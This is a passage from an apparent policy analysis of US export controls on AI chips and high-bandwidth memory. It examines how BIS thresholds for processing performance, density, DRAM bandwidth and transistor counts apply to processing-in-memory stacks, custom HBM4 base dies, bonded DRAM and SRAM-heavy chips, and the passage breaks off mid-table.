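Grunewald and Akula want BIS to publish warning signs, called "red flags", about suspicious packages containing advanced HBM. A company that encounters a red flag must look into the customer and the intended use. If doubts remain, it should ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence.

Red Flag 19, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in 2023, would not cover packages that join HBM to a weak processor. It warns chip factories about products that combine HBM with more than 50 billion transistors, since these are probably advanced processors, and a weak processor has far fewer. In January 2025, BIS added a stricter rule that requires factories and packaging companies to presume that any chip made with an advanced process is a controlled processor. An approved packaging company can overcome this presumption by attesting that the finished package has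 fewer than 30 billion transistors, even if it contains HBM, so weak processors would usually pass.

A new red flag would have to describe the opposite combination, a lot of HBM with very little processing. Packaging companies are best placed to notice it. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), on the January 2025 rule, pointed out that a chip factory ships its wafers before the final package exists, and that only the packaging company can check the transistor count of the result. That company also sees how much memory it is attaching.

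However, a red-flag warning is useful only if the package requires a licence. A packaging company might investigate an order and find a slow but working processor beside several stacks of HBM. If it decides that the package's dominant function is processing, it may conclude that the rules require no licence, despite the red flag. For the warning to work, BIS would first have to explain when it regards such a package as memory. Even then, the warning would mainly help companies that want to comply.

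Grunewald and Akula also recommend investigating suppliers and paying rewards to whistleblowers. A bill in Congress, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would fund such rewards from the penalties. Rewards suit this kind of case because a package can look legitimate on paper while employees know why the customer wants it. But a penalty requires a violation, and a supplier could argue that it followed the exclusion as written. A clearer exclusion would therefore help investigators as well as exporters. Grunewald and Akula would raise BIS's budget by 60 percent, to $303 million, because the agency has few people to pursue such cases.

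Extending the counts in License Exception HBM would achieve less. Those counts show that each stack went into a finished package, but not whether the package was diverted. Checking the final customer would reveal more, but BIS cannot easily do this in China.

Memory makers may have their own reasons to vet their customers. 한승곤 reports that Samsung and SK hynix could face a US investigation if their memory turned up in Chinese AI chips, even if neither company had sold it there. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, faced one in 2024 after its chips appeared in a Huawei product, and the United States then ordered it to stop supplying AI chips to China. The threat is credible, but it can be carried out only after someone has found the memory.

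BIS could also change the rule itself, but deleting the exclusion would not be enough. A package of 50 by 50 millimetres with one HBM3E stack has a bandwidth density of 0.5 GB per second per square millimetre, well below the threshold.

A limit on the total memory bandwidth of a finished package would work better. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) already uses total DRAM bandwidth to decide which license applications for advanced processors receive case-by-case review. If BIS applied a bandwidth limit to every package, it could cover both token processors and fast decode chips. The limit would also cover some network equipment and programmable chips that use HBM for ordinary purposes, so BIS would have to write exemptions, and smugglers would look for ways to exploit them.

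### HBM with arithmetic units in its memory banks

In 2021 Samsung announced HBM-PIM, where PIM stands for "processing in memory". It is a stack of HBM2 in which some of the DRAM dies have small arithmetic units next to their banks, the blocks into which a die divides its memory cells. The processor can send a command that makes many banks read at once. Each arithmetic unit multiplies the data from its banks by an input and adds up the products, so only the totals, rather than all the data, have to leave through the stack's pins.

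The first version performed about 1.2 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Each two-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, which count as two operations, so the arithmetic units could take in about 1,200 GB of weights per second. The stack's pins could deliver only 307 GB per second. The extra bandwidth is very useful for decode.

This stack has a TPP of about 20. If it counted as a processor, it would fall far below the thresholds in paragraphs a and b, and the exclusion might also take it out of paragraph c.

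HBM-PIM almost certainly counts as memory. The exclusion applies to packages that combine HBM with a logic chip, but HBM-PIM's arithmetic units are part of the DRAM dies. The only separate logic is the base die, which the note treats as an interface. The stack also works as ordinary HBM when the processor does not use its arithmetic units. Assuming the same area as for other stacks, 110 square millimetres, its external bandwidth density is 2.8, so paragraph c applies.

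A more powerful version would be harder to classify. The text of entry 3A090 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in February 2025 lists "in-memory processors" among the chips that paragraphs a and b can cover. BIS evidently thinks that a memory that computes can be a processor, but it does not say how much computing that takes. A stack with 100 times the arithmetic throughput of the first HBM-PIM would have a TPP of about 2,000, and might then match both paragraph c and one of the processor paragraphs, a or b. The dominant-function test would not obviously settle which applies, because it refers only to packages with a separate logic chip.

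SK hynix has put similar arithmetic units into GDDR6, an ordinary graphics memory. One of these chips performs about 1 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its arithmetic units read about 1,000 GB per second, while its pins deliver 64 GB per second. The package measures 168 square millimetres, which gives a bandwidth density of 0.4 GB per second per square millimetre at the pins and about 6 at the arithmetic units. If only the pins count, as the note's wording suggests, this memory is outside paragraph c.

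### Custom base dies in HBM4

Through HBM3E, memory makers generally produced the base die in their own DRAM factories. Its transistors were fairly slow and did little besides routing data and testing the stack. For HBM4, SK hynix has TSMC make the base die in a logic process, and Samsung uses an advanced logic process of its own. The smaller, faster transistors leave room for other functions.

A large customer can now ask for a custom base die. The die might contain the memory controller, which schedules reads and writes and normally takes up space on the processor. It could also contain SRAM, or arithmetic units that work on data before the stack sends it to the processor.

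Moving the memory controller leaves the stack under paragraph c, because a controller is part of a control interface in the plain sense of the term. Arithmetic units make the classification less clear. The interface clause covers a logic chip "designed as a control interface" that includes the circuits for sending and receiving signals. A base die with both an interface and arithmetic units has those circuits, but it was designed to be more than an interface. If the clause no longer applies, the exporter has to consider the dominant function.

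If arithmetic units take up a small part of the base die, the stack still counts as memory, because the designer bought it to deliver about 2,000 GB per second to the processor beside it. But a company could instead fill most of the base die with arithmetic units and use the stack by itself as a small AI chip. The stack would then be a processor with its memory on top, and the exclusion would seem to apply.

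Such a chip might also escape paragraphs a and b. A base die of 110 square millimetres would need about 14.5 TPP per square millimetre to reach a TPP of 1,600. Nvidia's H100 achieves about 19 across its whole die, but a base die also needs space for the interface and the vertical connections to the DRAM, so many designs would fall below 1,600.

The text does not specify where between these extremes memory becomes a processor. The best guide is probably whether the stack still supplies its full bandwidth to another chip. If it does, a Chinese company could use it in the way BIS wanted to prevent, and BIS would have good reason to call it memory however much arithmetic it performs.

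The new base dies also make the processor next to them harder to measure. Some thresholds in paragraphs a and b depend on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the advanced logic dies, so more logic area lowers the score. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to leave out all HBM area, because HBM "is memory, not logic". This made no difference when base dies came from DRAM factories, because the older type of transistor in those dies did not count anyway.

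Eight HBM4 base dies made in an advanced logic process would have a combined area of 880 square millimetres. Counting that area would cut the performance density of an 800-square-millimetre processor by more than half. BIS's answer appears to rule this out for ordinary HBM. But BIS also tells companies to count every level when they stack logic on logic, and a base die full of arithmetic units is hard to describe as memory, so both its area and its TPP might have to count.

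### DRAM bonded directly onto a processor

Engineers can shorten the path between memory and processor further by putting the DRAM on top of the processor and joining the two by hybrid bonding. A factory polishes the faces of two wafers or dies until they are extremely flat, then presses them together and heats them so that the insulating surfaces and the copper contacts fuse. The contacts can be very close together because there is no solder between them. Solder bumps spaced 50 micrometres apart allow 400 connections per square millimetre, while copper contacts 5 micrometres apart allow 40,000.

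With so many connections, each one can be slow. For example, 100,000 data connections running at 1 gigabit per second deliver 12,500 GB per second, about two and a half times as much as six HBM3 stacks. The short distance also saves energy.

Capacity is the main drawback. At the same storage density as an HBM3 die, one layer of DRAM covering an 800-square-millimetre processor holds about 14.5 GiB. A model with 70 billion one-byte parameters would need five such layers, or several chips. DRAM also loses its charge faster when it is hot, and the processor directly underneath produces a lot of heat.

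A finished chip of this kind easily passes the dominant-function test, because it exists to process data and its DRAM connects to other chips only through the processor. BIS would therefore classify it by its processing power. If the processor is slow enough, the chip falls outside entry 3A090 despite its very fast memory. It would be of little use for diversion, because nobody could readily reuse its DRAM with another processor, but it might still be a good decode chip.

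The rule is less clear about DRAM that one company exports for another to bond. Its bandwidth density is 15.6 GB per second per square millimetre (12,500 GB per second over 800 square millimetres), far above the threshold. But the formula uses the area of a "package or stack", and an unbonded die is neither, unless it counts as a stack of one. A whole wafer fits that description even less well. The bandwidth also depends on how fast the processor runs the connections, and the exporter may not know which processor the buyer will use. BIS could resolve both problems by basing the calculation on the die's own area and the highest speed it supports.

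The same uncertainty affects chip factories. In 2027, an approved packaging company will be able to overcome the presumption about advanced processors if a chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, or fewer than 35 billion if it contains no HBM. For a chip with 33 billion transistors and a layer of bonded DRAM, the company can therefore overcome the presumption only if that layer is not HBM. The layer's density suggests that it is HBM. But the note that extends the term to other fast DRAM explains paragraph c, while the presumption concerns paragraph a, and BIS has not said whether the wider meaning also applies to paragraph a.

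The Semiconductor Industry Association came close to raising this problem in March 2025, when it asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors from the presumption. It suggested that if BIS was worried about small chips packaged with HBM, the exemption could exclude any chip with HBM or "HBM equivalent capability (e.g., die-to-die connection)". Such wording would cover bonded DRAM without requiring anyone to decide whether it is HBM, although BIS would still have to say how much bandwidth counts as equivalent.

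A better definition would not affect a Chinese company that bonds Chinese DRAM to a Chinese processor, because it imports neither part. But the company does need bonding machines. Grunewald and Akula noted in February 2026 that the US equipment controls did not cover the tools for hybrid bonding, and recommended adding them because future generations of HBM will probably need the technique too. For bonded DRAM, controlling those machines would probably matter more than any change to paragraph c.

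## How the rules measure a processor, with or without HBM

Paragraphs a and b of entry 3A090 cover finished AI chips and measure them only by arithmetic speed and silicon area. Two processors that match on both measures get the same result, even if one has six stacks of HBM and the other has none. A company therefore cannot avoid the control on a fast processor by leaving out HBM.

The paragraphs use two figures: total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic.

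### Total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines TPP as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

and tells exporters to add up the results for all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, which is most of the work in running a neural network. Datasheets usually count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. An exporter can usually just multiply the operations per second on the datasheet by the bit length.

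BIS adopted this formula in October 2023. The original 2022 entry multiplied bit length by trillions of "operations" per second without defining an operation. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), one commenter objected that the industry had no consistent definition either. Another pointed out that a programmable chip has no calculating ability until someone configures it. BIS considered publishing a guide to the old calculation but simplified the calculation instead.

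Most chips can run at several speeds, so BIS also specifies which one counts. Exporters must use the highest theoretical rate, which BIS assumes is the highest rate the manufacturer advertises. If a chip supports several bit lengths, exporters must use the one that gives the highest TPP. Some chips run faster on sparse matrices, which contain many zeros, because they can skip the zeros, but exporters must use the speed for dense matrices.

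The TPP formula uses the bit length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. For example, a chip that performs 100 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second, each with a 4-bit weight and a 16-bit input, has a TPP of 2 × 100 × 16, or 3,200. Using the weight's bit length instead would give 800. Designers often shorten weights to save memory, but that alone does not lower the TPP.

Shortening both numbers lets a chip perform more operations per second for the same TPP. Many processors double their speed when the bit length halves, which leaves their TPP unchanged. A chip built only for 4-bit arithmetic can perform 600 trillion operations per second with a TPP of 2,400, while an 8-bit chip reaches that TPP at 300 trillion. If a model works equally well in 4 bits, the first chip does twice as much useful work.

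### The H200's score

Nvidia's H200 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on dense matrices, which is 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. The other formats give the same result or a lower one:

| Number format | Operations per second (trillions) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | 4,288 |
| 16-bit | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 15,832 |

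Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for sparse matrices. Counting those would double the TPP to 31,664.

The case-by-case review policy of January 2026 also uses TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limit at 21,000, alongside a limit on DRAM bandwidth. The H200's TPP is about a quarter below the TPP limit.

### Performance density and the thresholds

BIS added performance density in 2023 to stop buyers from replacing one controlled chip with several smaller ones that together are equally powerful. The area used to calculate it includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, whose current-carrying part rises above the silicon surface. Chip factories generally adopted these transistors at the 16 or 14 nanometre generation. The H200's processor die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.

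The thresholds are as follows. The last column applies to chips that nobody designed or marketed for data centres.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | Chips not for data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | Covered |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Covered only if TPP is 4,800 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Not covered |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Covered only if TPP is 4,800 or more |

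A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more always falls under a.1, so the other three lines matter only for slower chips.

If an H200 were divided into nine equal parts, each sold as a separate chip, each chip would have a TPP of 1,759 and the H200's density of 19, so a.2 would still apply. With ten parts, each chip would have a TPP of 1,583 and fall outside both paragraphs.

Above a TPP of 1,600, a designer can stay outside the control only by spreading the arithmetic over more silicon. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 needs about 811 square millimetres of advanced logic to avoid paragraph a, which is close to the largest die that factories normally make. It needs more than 3,000 square millimetres to avoid paragraph b as well. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs about 750 square millimetres to avoid both.

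Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, was just below these limits. Its die is as large as the H200's, but many of the arithmetic units are disabled. This lowered the TPP to 2,368 without reducing the area, so the density fell to 2.9. The H20 was therefore outside both paragraphs, although the US government separately told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China.

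SRAM on a logic die counts towards the area too, so a chip with a lot of on-chip memory has a lower performance density than one filled with arithmetic units.

The definition does not say how to treat chips made entirely with older, planar transistors. They have no area that counts, so calculating their density would mean dividing by zero. The sensible reading is that the density tests do not apply and that such a chip falls under entry 3A090 only at a TPP of 4,800. Factories can make these chips on much older equipment. Under this reading, a new design that performs well in an old process would have three times as much room below the TPP threshold as one that needs a modern process.

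### Chips for data centres and chips for other uses

BIS excluded slower chips that manufacturers do not design or sell for data centres, so that the control would not gradually extend to more consumer products as they improved.

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090D, a gaming card for China, has a TPP of about 4,700 and a density of about 7.7. It falls outside paragraphs a and b because Nvidia sells it for gaming. If Nvidia marketed the same chip for data centres, a.2 would apply. A Chinese company could still install gaming cards in a data centre, since the exclusion depends on the manufacturer's design and marketing.

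The original RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, which is too high for the exclusion. BIS created License Exception NAC in 2023 for chips like this and for data-centre chips in paragraph b. An exporter that wants to ship them to China notifies BIS, which has 25 days to review the notice with other agencies. If no agency objects, the exporter can ship without an individual licence, but not to military users.

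### Which chips count as processors

BIS clearly meant paragraphs a and b to control more than GPUs. A note to them lists the kinds of chip they include: graphics, tensor, neural, vision and text processors, programmable logic, custom chips and "in-memory processors".

A listed chip is controlled only if it also fits one of the two paragraphs, which both cover "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" that reach the thresholds. An in-memory processor that uses ordinary digital adders and multipliers has digital processing units, so BIS can measure it like any other processor. BIS did not define the phrase in the entry, so it is arguable whether it covers chips that do most of their arithmetic with analogue signals.

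A chip can also fall under these paragraphs without being on the list. The note does not mention CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers and servers, but under the text as written, a CPU that passes the thresholds needs a licence. BIS did name CPUs in a separate, broader control that it updated at the same time. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, concluded that BIS probably either did not intend to control CPUs or did not expect them to reach the thresholds for years.

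CSET has analysed more than 900 AI chip products and found some CPUs above the thresholds. Three models of Tachyum's Prodigy processor and Tesla's D1 appeared to need a full licence for China, while 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs appeared to qualify for License Exception NAC. The D1, which Tesla built for AI training, has no HBM of its own, and few CPUs have any. Some classifications are uncertain because CSET could not find the die area of every product, but this does not affect the legal point that a processor can exceed the thresholds without HBM.

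CPUs have reached these speeds because designers have added units for multiplying matrices. Some cloud companies now use CPUs to run AI models. Alibaba Cloud has advertised Intel's Xeon CPUs as an alternative to dedicated AI chips, and the South Korean company Naver has moved some applications from Nvidia GPUs to Xeons.

The peak-speed rule is harder to apply to CPUs, because manufacturers rarely publish their operations per second. CSET calculated the figure by multiplying the operations per core in each clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. But a CPU has a base clock speed and a higher boost speed, and CSET noted that BIS had not told companies which to use.

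The choice between base and boost speed can decide the classification. For example, a CPU might have 64 cores, each performing 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, and 1,500 square millimetres of advanced logic. At a base speed of 1.9 billion cycles per second, its TPP is 1,992 and its density is 1.3, so neither paragraph applies. At a boost speed of 2.9 billion, its TPP is 3,041 and its density is 2.0, so it falls under b.1. CSET used the boost speed where it was available, which seems right because BIS wants the maximum theoretical rate.

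CSET did not reach a conclusion on whether BIS should exempt CPUs. An exemption would give Chinese companies more chips for running models, so they could save their scarcer AI chips for developing new models. But controlling CPUs could push Chinese buyers towards Chinese designs and reduce sales for American companies such as Intel, which earned 27 percent of its 2023 revenue in China. CSET also expected that if CPUs were controlled, Intel and AMD would disable the matrix units in versions for China, much as Nvidia disabled parts of its GPUs.

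### Processors inside larger products

BIS treats a controlled processor inside a computer more strictly than HBM inside a package. A commenter on the 2022 rule asked BIS to apply section 770.2, which BIS later relied on for HBM, to a computer containing one controlled processor. BIS refused because exporters could then avoid the control by putting the processor in a larger product. Such a computer falls under a companion entry, 4A090.

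Other entries on the control list have similar paragraphs for products that meet the processor thresholds, but the HBM threshold does not determine whether those paragraphs apply. A server with an H200 is therefore still controlled because of its processor. Adding HBM does not bring a server under control if its processor is below the thresholds.

### What peak arithmetic leaves out

TPP is a good guide to a chip's value for training, which usually depends on arithmetic speed. Training was BIS's main concern in 2023, when it revised the thresholds after learning that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training as controlled ones.

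TPP is a much poorer guide to decode speed. CSET notes that its calculation of peak speed assumes memory bandwidth is not a bottleneck, but in decode it usually is. In the earlier example of one user and a 70-billion-parameter model, generating 69 tokens per second takes arithmetic equivalent to a TPP of only about 77.

With the memory bandwidth of three Nvidia chips, the same example gives these limits:

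| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Maximum tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 48 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 69 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 57 |

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200's maximum decoding speed is over 40 percent higher. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, yet its maximum decoding speed is also higher than the H100's. Real speeds are lower than these maximums, and the H100 and H200 gain an advantage in prefill and when they serve many users at once. The H20 is far behind both in training. But a company that mainly wants to run models for a few users at a time would lose little by buying an H20 instead of an H200.

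### Many small chips together

Paragraphs a and b also apply to each chip separately, so chips with a TPP below 1,600 fall outside both, however many a customer buys. In 2023 BIS contrasted this chip-by-chip approach with an older control on computers, which adds up performance across several chips.

Training is awkward to split across many small processors because they have to exchange a great deal of data, but decode is easier to split. For example, a processor with a TPP of 1,500 could use 12 chips of GDDR7, a graphics memory that falls well below the HBM threshold. Each memory chip supplies 128 GB per second and holds 3 GB, so the processor has 1,536 GB per second of bandwidth and 36 GB of capacity. Four of these processors together have 6,144 GB per second and 144 GB, which is more bandwidth than an H200 and about as much capacity.

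If the four processors share the 70-billion-parameter model equally, they need about 11.4 milliseconds to read the weights for each token. They also have to combine their results, typically twice in each of the model's 80 or so layers. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, the exchanges add 1.6 milliseconds, which limits the four processors to about 77 tokens per second, compared with 69 for the H200. The four processors would take up more space than an H200 and probably use more power, and their combined TPP is less than 40 percent of an H200's. But they would be competitive with it for this task, even though none of them uses HBM or is controlled.

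Some BIS rules are based on a whole installation. Since 2022, BIS has restricted items for supercomputers in China, but that rule depends on what the exporter knows about the end use. One commenter warned BIS that an operator could start with a computer below the limit and quietly upgrade it later with parts from other suppliers.

The November 2026 rule on remote access also adds up computing power across chips. According to Morrison Foerster, its threshold for a data centre's services to Chinese companies is 12 million TPP, or about 758 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips between them.

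But this licence requirement applies only to shipments of advanced computing items that BIS already controls. An exporter could supply 10,000 processors with a TPP of 1,500 each, a total TPP of 15 million, without a licence under the new rule. Paragraphs a and b would not require a licence to send them directly to China either.

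## Bandwidth tests for finished chips, and why they count only DRAM

BIS has twice included a measure of data movement in its published rules on finished chips. In 2022 it measured the links between chips and ignored memory. In 2026 it limited memory bandwidth but counted only DRAM, so a processor that keeps its data in on-chip SRAM can have very fast memory without reaching the limit.

### The 2022 test of links between chips

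The original version of entry 3A090, from October 2022, controlled a chip only if it reached an arithmetic threshold and could also move at least 600 GB per second through its inputs and outputs. BIS did not count links to volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power is off. DRAM and SRAM are both volatile, so the speed at which a processor read its HBM did not affect whether the chip was controlled.

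The test therefore measured the speed of a chip's non-memory links, which matters more for training than for decode. A processor with 4,800 GB per second of memory bandwidth and 500 GB per second across its other links would have fallen outside the 2022 entry, however fast its arithmetic. A manufacturer could also avoid the test easily by slowing those links to 590 GB per second and leaving the rest of the chip unchanged.

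BIS removed the test a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that introduced performance density. The change made fast processors with slow links subject to export controls, and it also left paragraphs a and b with no measure of data movement.

### The licence demand for the H20

From April 2025, Nvidia needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, even though the chip was outside the published thresholds in paragraphs a and b. The likely reason is that the H20 is useful for running models, because its memory is faster than the H100's.

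The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence requirement by notifying a company directly. In January 2025 it amended its foreign direct product rules to make clear that it can also do this for foreign-made goods. A notice works quickly but does not change the published thresholds. Another company designing a chip with modest arithmetic performance and fast memory could not tell from entry 3A090 how much bandwidth would trigger a licence requirement.

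### The two limits of January 2026

The first published limit on memory bandwidth came in January 2026, in the rule that made sales of the H200 possible. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now reviews an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB per second. BIS says the H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, argued that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology industry, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

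Paragraphs a and b still determine whether a chip needs a licence, based only on its arithmetic performance and area. A chip with very fast DRAM but a TPP of only 1,500 needs no licence under either paragraph, so the new bandwidth limit never applies to it.

For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, 6,500 GB per second would allow at most about 93 tokens per second for one user, compared with 69 on an H200. BIS left some room above the H200, but not enough for four stacks of HBM4, the next generation of memory, at full speed. Three stacks deliver 6,144 GB per second and four deliver 8,192.

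Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined bandwidth between the chip and all its DRAM, both inside the package, such as HBM, and outside it, such as the GDDR memory on a graphics card. A designer therefore cannot get under the limit by replacing HBM with many GDDR chips.

BIS does not specify whether to use the memory's maximum speed or the speed at which the processor runs it, but the H200 shows that BIS must mean the second. The H200's six HBM3E stacks would deliver about 7,500 GB per second at full speed, which is over the limit, but the chip runs them at a total of about 4,800 GB per second. A manufacturer could therefore bring a faster chip under the limit by slowing its memory. The applicant has to explain any change to the specifications since launch, so BIS would at least know about it.

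### Memory reached over an interconnect

Total DRAM bandwidth excludes traffic to DRAM that the chip reaches "remotely over an interconnect medium" if the exporter has already counted that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. Interconnect bandwidth is the total two-way transfer rate over all the chip's inputs and outputs, except links to other chips in the same package. The exporter must count any other DRAM traffic in total DRAM bandwidth.

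These definitions prevent an exporter from leaving traffic out of both figures. They also prevent anyone from relabelling HBM as an interconnect, because HBM is in the same package. But the January rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth and only requires exporters to report it, whereas BIS tested a similar quantity in 2022.

Suppose a chip reads its own HBM at 4,000 GB per second and DRAM in a separate cabinet at 3,000, for a combined 7,000. If the exporter reports the cabinet's share as interconnect bandwidth, the chip's total DRAM bandwidth is only 4,000. The application would then get case-by-case review, whereas one for a chip with 7,000 GB per second of HBM would start from a presumption of denial. Reviewers would see both figures and could still refuse the licence. BIS also does not define "remotely", so it is somewhat unclear whether DRAM on a plug-in card next to the processor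 counts as remote.

### Conditions for case-by-case review

In addition to setting numerical limits, the policy requires an applicant to certify the following. BIS applies the presumption of denial to any application that lacks the certification or a commitment to provide it before export.

| Subject | What the applicant must show or provide |
|---|---|
| Specifications | TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, capacity of the DRAM in the package and peak power use |
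| American supply | Exports will not delay US customers' orders or divert factory capacity from chips for them |
| Volume | Total TPP shipped to China and Macau is at most half of what US customers have received of the same product |
| End use | No military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and no parties under certain other restrictions |
| Remote users | A list of intended cloud customers from China, Russia and six other places, and the buyer's procedures for screening users |
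| Cloud services | Limits on passing on model weights trained on the chips, and no access for prohibited parties |
| Security | A description of the buyer's physical security |
| Testing | A US laboratory, independent of all parties, confirms the specifications in the United States before each shipment |

The volume condition matters most for chips designed for the Chinese market. A manufacturer can ship China up to half as many units of a chip as US customers have received, so 400,000 units for US customers would allow up to 200,000 for China. The H20 is well within both numerical limits, but a chip like it would fail the volume condition unless US customers bought it too. This makes it hard for a manufacturer to design a new chip just below the limits and sell it only in China.

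The laboratory can test a sample from each shipment instead of every chip, but it must do so in the United States. Case-by-case review likewise covers only exports from the United States, so a chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial.

So does a chip for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, even though the same company could apply for case-by-case review of a shipment to Shanghai. BIS does not explain why. It may prefer a known site in China to a subsidiary whose ownership is harder to trace, but as a result a Chinese company has a better chance of getting an H200 at home.

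Morrison Foerster lists four main changes in the November 2026 rule, and none of them alters these limits. The rule's remote-access threshold of 12 million TPP counts only arithmetic performance. An operator who replaced H100s with the same number of H200s, which have faster memory, could therefore serve more users without getting any closer to the threshold.

### Chips with no DRAM

A chip that keeps all its data in SRAM has a total DRAM bandwidth of zero, so it is always under the bandwidth limit, even if it reads its memory ten times as fast as an H200. If its TPP is between 4,800 and 21,000, it needs a licence but can qualify for case-by-case review. If its TPP is below 1,600, it needs no licence under entry 3A090.

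The limit does apply to DRAM bonded directly onto a processor, because the definition covers DRAM chips wherever they are and however they connect to the processor. The bonded design described earlier would exceed the limit, at 12,500 GB per second. Replacing DRAM with SRAM therefore helps a designer stay under the January rule's limit, but moving DRAM closer to the processor does not.

BIS gave no reason for counting only DRAM. One likely reason is that DRAM bandwidth is easy to establish, as it is for a separate HBM stack. Manufacturers advertise it, and a laboratory can confirm it without knowing the processor's internal layout, which companies often keep secret.

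BIS also designed the policy around particular products, aiming to allow the H200 and its equivalents and exclude faster chips. All of these chips use HBM, so DRAM bandwidth was enough to separate them.

### The transistor allowance for chips without HBM

BIS takes the absence of HBM as a sign of a less powerful chip. That absence also makes it easier for factories and packaging companies to overcome the January 2025 presumption that a chip is a controlled processor. They can overcome it if a designer that BIS trusts provides the chip's TPP and performance density. Otherwise, an approved packaging company can count the transistors, as can the factory if it packages the chip itself outside China and the other restricted countries.

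The Bureau of Industry and Security set these limits for the count:

| Date of export | Chip with HBM | Chip without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | Not stated |
| 2029 onwards | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

The text applies the 35 billion limit to exports "completed in 2027" and the next limit to those completed in 2029 or later. Read literally, the text gives chips without HBM no extra allowance in 2028. BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to last through that year, but a cautious factory would want that in writing. The last paragraph of the same note apparently contains another mistake, since it requires factories to presume that a chip is controlled when its count is below the limit. BIS's January explanation applied that presumption to chips above the limit,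 which is surely what BIS meant.

The presumption exists because customers can lie about a chip's performance, so BIS wanted a figure that a factory could check itself. The factory gets a rough transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimetre. If the result is too close to the limit, the factory can get a better estimate from the design file. BIS considered a package below the limit very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip.

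The transistor limit is one of the few tests in which SRAM counts against a chip, because each bit takes six transistors. A chip with 500 megabytes of SRAM needs 24 billion transistors for the memory cells alone. That leaves 6 billion for everything else under the 30 billion limit, 11 billion under the 35 billion limit, and 16 billion under the 40 billion limit. If the designer used the whole increase from 30 to 40 billion for memory, the chip could hold about 208 megabytes more SRAM.

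The higher allowance thus most helps chips that use SRAM in place of HBM, because they need the extra transistors more than a phone chip does. BIS's reasoning holds for most chips, since a processor without HBM is usually meant for a phone, a car or an ordinary computer, but the few AI chips without HBM get the same allowance.

Overcoming the presumption does not exempt a chip from paragraph a, so a chip with 34 billion transistors and a TPP of 5,000 still needs a licence. A factory that knows the chip's TPP cannot ignore it. The allowance only changes how much proof the factory needs before it can treat the chip as uncontrolled.

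이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS's November 2026 rule also bars some designers from using the transistor route. It excludes those that are located, or have their ultimate parent, in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in the five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, that the rule singles out for diversion risk. Their chips can now overcome the presumption only if BIS has approved or authorised the designer. According to 이, the aim was to stop Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia from dividing AI chips into parts with few enough transistors and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese factories.

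Because this change took effect before 2027, Chinese designers will never have the higher allowance for chips without HBM. The allowance will mainly help small companies elsewhere, and some of them may soon need it. Designers from Taiwan and many allied countries currently count as authorised without having applied for approval, but under BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), that arrangement lasts only until 31 December 2026. After that, a designer has to apply, and the application keeps it authorised for only 180 days. A small company still waiting for an answer when the 180 days end would have to rely on the transistor count.

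### Counting all memory bandwidth

An obvious fix is to drop the word "DRAM" and count the bandwidth of every memory a chip uses, but that would also count caches, which are very fast and found in almost every processor.

Consider again the 64-core server CPU from the discussion of TPP. Suppose each core can read 64 bytes from its innermost cache in every clock cycle. At 2.9 billion cycles per second, the cache bandwidth is

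64 cores × 64 bytes × 2.9 billion cycles per second ≈ 11,900 GB per second.

This is almost twice the January limit. Even at the base speed of 1.9 GHz, the bandwidth is about 7,800 GB per second. With 12 DDR5 modules, the same CPU would have a total DRAM bandwidth of only about 610 GB per second.

The next table repeats the calculation for four kinds of chip, with one or two 64-byte reads per cycle. The chips are hypothetical, with round figures. In the graphics chip, a "core" is one of the blocks into which the designer groups the arithmetic units.

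| Chip | Cores | Billion cycles per second | One read per cycle (GB/s) | Two reads per cycle (GB/s) |
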